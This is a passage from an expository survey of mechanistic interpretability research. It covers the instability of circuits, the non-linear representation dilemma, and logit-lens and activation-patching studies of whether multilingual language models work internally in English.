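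The team also replaced the contrast prompts with random noise added to the token vectors. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Some change is reasonable, because different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

Circuits with low overlap can still share a stable core. The team produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by changing several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The two most common, found in about 90% of circuits, run from feed-forward block 9 to block 10 and from block 10 to the output. Hanna and colleagues had found both blocks important in their original study.

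The Grenoble team acknowledge that unstable circuits do not prove that a model has several valid explanations. More prompts or better approximations might remove some of the instability. But if two explanations meet the same criteria on all possible data, collecting more data cannot help researchers choose between them.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Patching a neuron or attention head works well only if the component stores the variable that researchers care about. Many variables are spread over a whole hidden state, so researchers often train a map $\phi$ that rearranges the state and gives each variable its own coordinates. They run the network on two inputs, swap the coordinates for one variable and convert the result back:

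$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

The test succeeds if the network then gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of tests that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if the outputs match for every such swap. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear, but the theory does not require a linear map.

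Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a team from ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, proved that without a limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
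4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable in the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The team also proved that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computers. The third assumption can fail for some models, but earlier research suggests this is rare in practice.

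The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since no two inputs share a hidden state, the map can assign each state a unique number and set every coordinate to that number. For example, it might map "The boy near the cars" to (17, 17) and "The boys near the car" to (42, 42). Either coordinate then identifies the sentence, which is enough to work out the value of any variable in any algorithm.

Swapping the first coordinate of the first sentence gives (42, 17), a combination that no sentence produces. If the first coordinate represents the subject's grammatical number, the subject is now plural and the algorithm should output "greet". The third assumption guarantees that there is an unused hidden state from which the network predicts "greet", so the inverse map can send (42, 17) to that state. Small changes to the state leave the prediction the same, so there are more such states than combinations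 to place, and each combination can have its own.

A different algorithm uses a variable that records whether the two nouns match in number. It gives the verb the number of the second noun if they match and the opposite number if they don't. The nouns differ in number in both sentences, so the swap changes nothing and the output should still be "greets". Another map can send (42, 17) to a state that predicts "greets". The network is the same under both maps, so the map alone determines which algorithm the network appears to implement.

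The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one could be learned. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible neural network as the map, even Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

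In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and a linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

Flexible maps can also hide where a network stores a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, accuracy with linear maps dropped sharply in the third layer for two of the three algorithms, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in all layers. For the other algorithm, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small to find the match.

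This is a new form of the earlier dispute over probes, and Pimentel took part in both. The 2020 argument that a perfect probe would extract as much information from BERT as from the text also depended on the assumption that different sentences produce different vectors. A trained map, like a probe, can learn the task itself, in which case the intervention tests the map together with the model.

The theorem does not affect the original indirect object and greater-than circuits, because those studies patched whole components without a trained map. The Grenoble findings are more relevant to these circuits, since the tiny networks had several explanations even without one.

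### Possible answers

One answer is to allow only simple explanations. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is good reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as one would hope. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. A linear map would also miss variables stored in a non-linear form, which other researchers have found in recurrent networks. Researchers could use description length to penalise complex maps, as they do for complex probes, but they would face the same arbitrary choices of prior or training schedule.

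Simplicity is less help in choosing among the Grenoble group's XOR explanations, because several can be about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Testing on new inputs is a better check on flexible maps. The Zurich and Lausanne team tested a map that had generalised to new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in its training data. The test data therefore have to differ from the training data in the right way. But new inputs cannot distinguish the two XOR algorithms, because there are only four possible inputs and both algorithms get all of them right. Distinguishing them requires an intervention on which they disagree, such as the patch that sets R and S to 0.

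Another option is to accept several explanations, provided that each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This approach is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a model's output, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know which steps the model takes, since the two XOR algorithms consist of different steps.

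Two studies from 2026 also drop the assumption that each task has one circuit. Rai and colleagues group prompts before looking for circuits, and Franco and colleagues trace each prompt separately. Both approaches help if a model handles different prompts in different ways, but neither shows that the explanation of a single prompt is unique. For example, Franco and colleagues' search for influential signals may not find the smallest sufficient set, and removing a different set might have the same effect.

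The Grenoble group recommends reporting uncertainty. They suggest finding circuits on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling the result stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Of the eight combinations in the table, only agreement in GPT-2 small passes. Rai and colleagues do part of this by counting a circuit as failing on another version of a task only if its score drops by more than the noise they estimate from resampled test prompts. But they do not resample the prompts used to find the circuits, which is where the Grenoble group found so much variation.

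High overlap would not prove that a circuit is unique either. If a model had two equally good circuits and a method always picked the same one, the overlap would be a perfect 1.

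## Reading latent languages with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Unlike the trained maps in the Zurich and Lausanne proof, it cannot learn a task by itself, because it has nothing to train.

If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, the model's real output scores are

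$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k > \ell} F_k\Big)\, W_U$$

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would add:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne used the lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) to test the popular belief that a model trained mostly on English translates its input into English, works in English, and translates the answer back. They studied the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Of the two trillion tokens in the training text, 89.7% were English. Only 0.17% were German and 0.13% Chinese, but that still came to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens.

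### From "fleur" to "花"

The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and many tokens belong to several languages. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. The Lausanne team therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word, which could belong to only one language. There were three kinds:

- Translation: four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) with the translation missing.
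- Repetition: four Chinese words, each written twice, then a fifth written once.
- Cloze: a description with the word left out, such as something "used to play sports like soccer and basketball".

Chinese was the simplest language to test because the team found 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They could compare the probability of "花" directly with that of "flower". They also used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, of which only 45, 31 and 15 are single tokens. For the others, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. They left out words that share a first token with their English translation, such as the French "photographier".

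When the 7-billion-parameter model translates "fleur", the top word in the middle layers is "flower", and "花" takes over only near the end. The averages for translation into Chinese follow the same course. These are the three phases in the largest model, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Language with the higher probability | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither | About 20% |
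| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

The lens reveals almost nothing in the first half of the network, where its uncertainty is close to the 15 bits of a random choice among all 32,000 tokens. The English version of the correct word then appears quite suddenly. The cloze prompts, the two smaller models and a separate test on Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

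The results for the repetition task were less clear. English still came first in German, French and Russian, though by a smaller margin, while Chinese rose together with English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that a language with single-token words needs less of a detour through English. Their extra test on Estonian counts against this. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on repetition Estonian behaved most like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers. A simpler possibility is that a model can copy a word without working out what it means.

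### A concept space nearer to English

The last column of the table comes from a geometric analysis. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the output vectors $u_1, \dots, u_v$ of the words in the vocabulary, compared with how closely those vectors line up with one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

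Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "flower" with the output vector (1, 0, 0) and "花" with (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (1, 0, 3). Without normalisation, "flower" scores 1 and "花" scores 0. The squared cosines between the hidden state and the two word vectors are 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05. The same average over all pairs of word vectors, including each vector with itself, is 0.5. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives a squared energy of 0.1, so the energy is about 32%. The lens ranks "flower" first even though most of the hidden state lies in the third dimension, where both word vectors are zero.

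In Wendler and colleagues' account, the middle layers of Llama-2 work in a "concept space" and do not translate into English first. A concept lies close to all the words that can express it, and closest to the English one because the model has seen so much English. English is therefore a pivot for meaning but not for vocabulary. They infer this from the energy, which jumps around layer 70, when Chinese takes over and the model drops information it no longer needs and settles on a word. If the model had settled on an English word in the same way around layer 41, energy should have risen there too, but it stayed flat.

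The flat energy rules out a hidden state that contains little besides an English word. It is consistent with a concept that lies near English, but also with an English word stored alongside a lot of other information. In the small example, the third number could encode that the answer should be in Chinese, and the energy would be the same in both cases. The Lausanne group later used activation patching to test whether language and concept can be separated.

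### Why the team rejected the tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions for words as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail badly. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, because the lens consistently gave some tokens higher probabilities than the model did. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper's comparison differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often just the input token.

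Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a trained matrix and adds a trained vector, with a separate pair for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the result and the model's final prediction. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth.

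But this training target is a drawback for the question about English. When the final prediction is "花", the tuned lens learns to produce "花" from whatever the hidden state contains. In the example, a matrix that moves the third number into second place turns (1, 0, 3) into (1, 3, 0), and "花" now scores higher than "flower", 3 to 1. The results would show no English stage even if the model had one. Wendler and colleagues therefore kept the logit lens.

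That choice leaves the bias problem open for Llama-2. The model has found the right meaning by the time the lens shows "flower", because a general preference for English tokens could not explain why that English word appears rather than another. But such a preference could affect whether "flower" or "花" scores higher, which is the comparison that matters here.

### Models with other training mixes

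If English comes first because of the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change the result. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues in Kyoto compared three models with 13 billion parameters in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024). They used 166 words in four languages and multiplied the probabilities of each word's tokens to include words with more than one token.

| Model | Training text | Middle layers, answer in Japanese | Answer in French | Answer in Chinese |
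|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it Japanese | English and Japanese | Both, English higher | Both, English higher |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese | Mostly English | Mostly Japanese |

Swallow's further training was only a twentieth the size of Llama-2's original training, but it was enough to add a second latent language. LLM-jp seems to use whichever of its two main languages is closer to the target language. The result for Chinese may be inflated, however, because some of the Japanese and Chinese word pairs share a character, even though the researchers chose words that are written differently. The word for "principle" is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese, so a model that is about to write the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese one.

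The latent language may also affect the content of an answer. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and only later layers favoured the correct answer, April. September appeared at only one layer in Swallow and did not appear in LLM-jp. This is only one question, though, and September is also a common answer to questions about school years.

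All of these prompts ask for a single word. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, an Oxford and Google DeepMind study, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write whole sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. In Llama and Aya, English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for function words. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but showed no English equivalent for "du" or "le".

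Schut and colleagues conclude that these models make their choices about meaning in an English-centred space. They present this as a disagreement with the Lausanne group, though the two groups differ more over what to call the space than over what they measured. Schut and colleagues also found that they could steer a model towards a topic more effectively with vectors computed from English sentences than with vectors from the output language. But a concept space closer to English would produce the same result, and so would a model that represents topics more clearly in English.

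BLOOM, which was trained on a much more mixed set of languages, looks like the clearest exception. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tested its 7.1-billion-parameter version on exam questions in five languages and ran a language identifier on the words from the logit lens. English stayed below 0.1 throughout, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese reached 0.4 to 1 in the first ten layers. But Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often returns the input token in some models, including BLOOM, so the high early figures may reflect the language of the question rather than any language the model works in.

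### Three probes on the same hidden states

Two years after the Llama-2 study, another EPFL group asked how much these findings depend on the probe. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) studied up to 12 models and 27 languages. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a Gaussian mixture, a method that does not decode any words.

To build the mixture, they ran a model on up to 100 texts in each language and recorded the hidden states. At every layer, they then described each language's hidden states by their average $\mu_a$ and their spread $\Sigma_a$. The probability that a new hidden state belongs to language $a$ is

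$$q(a) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_a, \Sigma_a)}{\sum_b \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_b, \Sigma_b)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve for that language at the point $h$.

The earlier example shows how all three probes can be right and still disagree. Suppose hidden states from Chinese texts centre on (1, 0, 3) and those from English texts on (1, 0, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. For the hidden state (1, 0, 3), the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 73%, the tuned lens with the matrix above gives "花" 88%, and the mixture gives Chinese 99%. The logit lens measures which word the output layer would favour now, the tuned lens estimates what the model will eventually predict, and the mixture measures which language's texts usually produce such a hidden state. None of these is the single correct meaning of "the language the model is using", and there is no ground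 truth to compare them with.

The researchers tested the three probes on ordinary sentences and exam questions. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and ran a language identifier on them. In the second half of the network, the logit lens gave much more weight to English, while the tuned lens and the mixture favoured the language of the text. The gap was especially large in Llama-3.1. Between half and three quarters of the way through the model, the mixture already favoured the language of the text, while the logit lens still weighted English heavily.

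Bayazit and colleagues also measured how often the mixture and the logit lens gave the same language the highest probability in OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models with public training snapshots. Agreement was low throughout training, especially in Apertus. Some of the disagreement may be noise. In the early and middle layers of Apertus, the mixture gives no language a high probability, so a small difference can decide which language comes first.

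On ordinary text, the tuned lens and the mixture both lean towards the language of the text by design, so they aren't independent evidence against the logit lens. The mixture learns from the input and the tuned lens from the output, which are in the same language. A translation prompt, such as "fleur" to "花", would separate the two, but the study used the mixture only on ordinary text. The logit lens may instead lean towards English, because its continuations from some models were hard to interpret, and a language identifier has to assign even nonsense to some language, which may often be English.

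The score depends partly on the method used to measure it, as in the earlier disputes over probes. Comparisons between models are safer because the method stays the same. On translation prompts that involved no English, the researchers summed the probabilities of tokens that could begin the right word in each language, much as Wendler and colleagues had done. The second column below gives each model's accuracy on exam questions in 44 languages, a rough measure of how multilingual it is. A pivot occurs when the most probable language is not the language of the text.

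| Model | Exam accuracy | English in the logit lens (translation) | Pivots in the mixture (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Often high | To English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker | A temporary rise towards English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weakest, and the target language rises earlier | Almost all to languages other than English |

The decline of English from Llama-2 to Aya-23 to Apertus does not depend on any single figure from the lens. It also fits the results from Kyoto and Oxford, which came from other models and prompts. The changes across layers are less regular. In OLMo-2, which scores between Llama-2 and Aya-23, the mixture separates the languages clearly at almost every layer, and there is no mixing phase. Neither the subject of the questions nor instruction tuning made much difference, although the researchers had expected tuning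 to push models towards English.

### What holds for newer models

In several recent models, English still appears before the target language. Tamo and colleagues found that English dominated in Qwen-3-32B whatever the language of the question, and that the target language began to overtake it only around layer 55. They then retrained just the last two layers on examples in the right language. When the instructions were in English and the question was not, the share of answers in the language of the question rose from 8% to almost 100%. Retraining randomly selected layers also raised the share to 98%, so the result does not prove that the model chooses its language in the last two layers. But retraining random layers reduced accuracy on the questions to under 2%, while retraining the last two improved it.

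*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, LMU Munich, 2026) applies the logit lens to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The team gave mathematics problems in 11 languages to three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The answers were numbers, so the correct token was the same in every language. Within each model, the answer's logit lens rank improved along almost the same curve in all 11 languages. Hidden states for widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, were also more similar to those for English than hidden states for Swahili or Telugu were. The team takes this as a sign that the models' internal reasoning is centred on English. However, the matching curves show only that the answer emerges at similar depths, which would also happen if the models worked in no particular language.

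Outside researchers cannot run these tests on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the logit lens needs a model's hidden states and weights. The most recent evidence on open models comes from Oslo, where Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly by activation patching. A default towards English appeared 41% to 56% of the way through the layers, and the choice between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish came at 71% to 88%. In Gemma, a check with the logit lens gave the same order.

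## Separating language from meaning by activation patching

The logit lens shows which words a hidden state resembles, but not whether later layers use that resemblance. If Llama 2 holds the concept of a flower separately from the instruction to answer in Chinese, researchers should be able to replace one and keep the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried this with activation patching in *Separating Tongue from Thought*.

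### A book, a lemon and two pairs of languages

The donor prompt gives five German words with their Italian translations, then "Buch" (book) without one. The receiving prompt has the same format but translates from French to Chinese, and its last word is "citron" (lemon). Both stop at an opening quotation mark, where the model has to write the translation. The EPFL team saved the donor's residual stream at that mark after one layer, copied it to the same layer and position in the receiving run, and finished the run with Llama 2 7B. They repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers with 200 pairs of prompts. For each concept, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin a word for it, including synonyms.

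| Patched layer | Most probable answer | What the copied state supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing specific to the donor's task |
| About 12–16 | "Limone" (lemon in Italian) | The output language |
| Later | "Libro" (book in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

In the middle range, the copied state makes the model write Italian, but the model still takes the concept from "citron". The state at the quotation mark therefore encodes the output language before it encodes the concept.

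A patch that has no effect in the early layers could mean several things, so Dumas and colleagues ran a separate check. They wrote donor prompts in the same format but with random words in random languages, which left nothing to translate. Patching from these prompts did no harm up to layer 11, which suggests that until then the state at the quotation mark contains little more than the fact that an answer belongs there.

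Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B went through the same stages. However, "limone" was less probable in the last three, so their computations of language and concept seem to overlap more.

### Averaging a concept over languages

These results fit two accounts of how the model translates. The model might represent concept and language independently and combine them only when it predicts a word. Or it might entangle every concept with a language, for example by representing "lemon in French" as a single unit, and so need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages.

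To distinguish the two, the team moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced the states at one layer and all later ones. The model wrote "book" in Chinese when the states from "Buch" replaced those from "citron", a combination that never appeared in the first experiment. But a mechanism for translating German into Chinese could also produce this result.

They therefore averaged the states from five donor prompts for "book", each with a different pair of languages. If a state is the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a language vector $z_{\ell_i}$, the average of $k$ states is

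$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\big) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging the vectors for "book" across languages preserves the concept and mixes only the language information. If each language had its own unrelated vector for "book", no translation mechanism could use the average, and the Chinese word should become less probable.

It became more probable, though the paper plots the gain without stating its size. The same improvement appeared in the four other models above and in Aya 23 8B. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words brought no gain, so the variety of languages must be responsible. When the averaged states were patched into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, the model wrote definitions about as close to the reference definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself.

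This gain rules out complete entanglement but not partial entanglement. Suppose the state for "book" is (4, 2) in German and (4, −2) in Spanish. The average is (4, 0), which looks like a pure concept even if the second number encodes something specific to books in each language. The gain shows that the languages share a large component, but Dumas and colleagues accept that subtler entanglement is possible. They tested only simple words for things one can picture.

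Another problem is that Chinese was one of the five input languages, so part of the average came from the word the model was supposed to produce. The shared component could also simply be English. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in EuroLLM-1.7B by leaving English and both languages of the receiving prompt out of the average. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation of the same word, even early in training.

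As a control, they patched in states from a prompt that copies English words. For answers in Chinese and Russian, these states did no better than the average that excluded English, and sometimes did worse. This is evidence against a purely English concept space, although the comparison favours the average because it combines many states, while the control uses one.

Körner and colleagues also read the answers and found that patching did not always improve the translation itself. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the unpatched model chose "avocado" where the dataset expected "attorney". Most other languages have separate words for the two, so the average supplied the intended meaning and the patched model wrote "attorney". In another case, the unpatched model copied the French "tour" unchanged, and patching made it write "tower". Some of the gain in the EPFL study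 may have the same cause.

### Recalling facts in another language

At the University of Copenhagen, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found what looks like the opposite order. They patched the last token of prompts about facts in two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, and in mT5, which has an encoder and a decoder. The donor prompt was always in English. These are examples of the three kinds of pairs they used:

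| English donor | Receiving prompt | Telling answer | What the state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in its English spelling | The output language, but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in its Spanish spelling | The relation, but not yet the language |

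In XGLM and EuroLLM, all three answers were common at some layers. The relation, here "capital of", reaches the last token first, followed by the output language, and the model then retrieves the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same depth. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because the decoder can access the encoder's finished output at every layer, so it does not have to collect the two at different times.

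They contrast their result with the EPFL finding that language comes first. Most of the difference comes from the task. Both the book and lemon prompts are translation tasks, so the relation never changes and patching cannot show when the model determines it. The word to be translated plays the same part as the country in the fact prompts, and in both studies the model uses that word or country after determining the output language. Both sets of results therefore fit the same order, in which the model determines the relation first, then the language, then the particular answer.

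*Relation Before Entity* (2026) supports the first part of this order in four other models. When the researchers copied a state from a donor prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France, patches in the middle layers tended to produce "French" and patches in the late layers "Japanese". States from unrelated donor prompts produced the donor's relation in at most 3% of cases, so the middle stage is not a general side effect of patching.

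Patching can also separate word order from language and concept. In an example from *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), the receiving prompt asks for "green car" in French, where the noun comes first, and the donor prompt asks for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Without a patch, Llama 3 8B continues with "voiture" (car). A patch at layer 14 changes only the word order, giving "verte" (green). From layer 17 the language also changes, giving the Dutch "groene" (green), and from layer 19 the concept changes too, giving "rode" (red). Word order changed first, then language, then concept in eight of nine combinations of models and datasets. However, the separate effect of word order was usually small, and it was negligible in mGPT.

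### Four kinds of donor in Oslo

When a patch improves an answer, the donor may have supplied the content of that answer or only a general signal, such as which language to use. Qian and Scherrer designed their controls to separate the two. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then patched the last token of the prompt in the bad run, one layer at a time, using four kinds of donor:

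- matched: the state from the good run on the same sentence
- shuffled: the state from a good run on a different sentence
- mean: the average state over all the good runs
- difference: the average good state minus the average bad one, added to the existing state instead of replacing it

Only the matched donor contains the sentence's content. The table shows results for six pairs of directions in which the good run translated into English. The figures are gains in chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, here in English, on a scale from 0 to 100.

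| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors switch the output to English at the same point, regardless of which sentence they come from. The matched donor produces a larger gain only at layer 17, where its gain is 36.1, compared with 31.8 for the shuffled donor.

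Content also appeared at layer 17 in a reading test with four options per question. The team chose questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors stayed near the chance level of 0.25. This is only indirect evidence about content, because the answer is a single letter and a state that encoded only "B" would be enough. Translations into the same target language avoid this problem. In these, the matched donor improved the output by 1.79 points at layer 17, and the shuffled donor made it 2.35 points worse. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

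When the donor's target was another language, the switch usually came at layers 22 to 24, but patching often failed to cause it. At best, 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens gives clearer evidence for layer 24. As Gemma translates from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic text is at most 10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the end. The patches may have failed partly because the prompt still names the target language just before the patched token, where later layers can read it.

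Qian and Scherrer call the early switch an English default. The donors in the table all came from translations into English, so they show that the signal is independent of the sentence, but they cannot show on their own that Gemma falls back on English without a cue to do so. The logit lens gives better evidence for a default. During translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rises from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then falls to 3%. But English is present there too, as the source language. The early group also includes other widely used languages in Latin script, so "English default" may be too narrow a name.

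In both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the content arrived one layer after the switch to English. In Llama, the switch was gradual, and the matched donor was already slightly ahead when it happened.

### A signal that sparse features miss

Adding a single difference vector is enough to switch Gemma to English, but editing a few sparse-autoencoder features is not. Qian and Scherrer measured how much of that vector the 50 best features could reproduce. The share was 80% at layer 13 but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch takes place. When they removed features for the original language and added features for English, at most 5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76% to 97% for the matched, mean and difference donors.

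For closely related languages, they found the reverse. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian, but changing those features did not change the language. They conclude that sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a signal to be causally effective at that position. The English half of the argument is stronger, because for the related languages even copying the entire state had almost no effect, which left little for the features to reproduce.

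The test also depends on how well the autoencoders reconstruct the hidden state. Gemma's reconstructed 90% to 96% of it, but Llama's reconstructed only 26% to 55%, too little for the test to be worth running. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports more success with a different kind of sparse feature. Replacing one language's late-layer features with another's raised the new language's words in the model's ranking, though a higher rank does not guarantee that the model writes in that language.

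### Earlier results under the Oslo controls

A shuffled donor would probably not change the "limone" result, because the EPFL donor was already about a different concept. The Copenhagen result is more vulnerable because every donor there was English. The English spelling "Berlin" might therefore reflect the early switch to English rather than a general stage at which models set the output language. With Arabic or Korean donors, the language might appear only after the answer, in which case the order of relation, language and answer would hold only for English.

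The choice of Italian could matter in the same way, since it is also a widely used language in Latin script. A simple check would be to patch the French-to-Chinese state into the German-to-Italian prompt. *Separating Syntax from Language* provides some evidence that the EPFL order would hold in that test, because its prompts included Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and on average the language still came before the concept. However, the model had to produce only single words or short phrases for those prompts, and whole sentences for the Oslo prompts. The two sets of prompts may simply differ in how long the model can delay choosing a language.

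### Agreement in English, Spanish and other languages

Grammar varies more between languages than the concept of a lemon does, so a model is less likely to share grammatical mechanisms across languages. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) compared how Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. They patched activations between sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

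Attention head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects differ mainly along one direction, and later feed-forward neurons read the subject's number from that direction. One neuron in the same layer promotes English plural forms such as "are" when its value is positive and singular forms such as "is" when it is negative. Negative values also promote a few plural verbs in other languages, including the Spanish "continúan" (they continue), so the neuron is an imperfect number detector.

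Finding the same head in both languages does not prove that they share a signal. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and in a Chinese model of the same design, although the two were trained separately. Similar circuits can therefore develop without any shared representation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested for a shared signal by taking the number direction $d$ from English sentences and adding it to the head's output, or subtracting it, while Gemma read Spanish:

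$$\mathrm{Attn}' = \mathrm{Attn} \pm \alpha\, d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made Gemma prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. Other likely next words hardly changed, so the intervention was fairly specific to grammatical number.

The researchers found a corresponding head in Gemma 7B and another in Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects. Spanish also relied more on a late feed-forward block and used its own neurons there, so the two circuits are not identical. The evidence that the signal is language-independent is also limited, because it comes from two related languages in one family of models.

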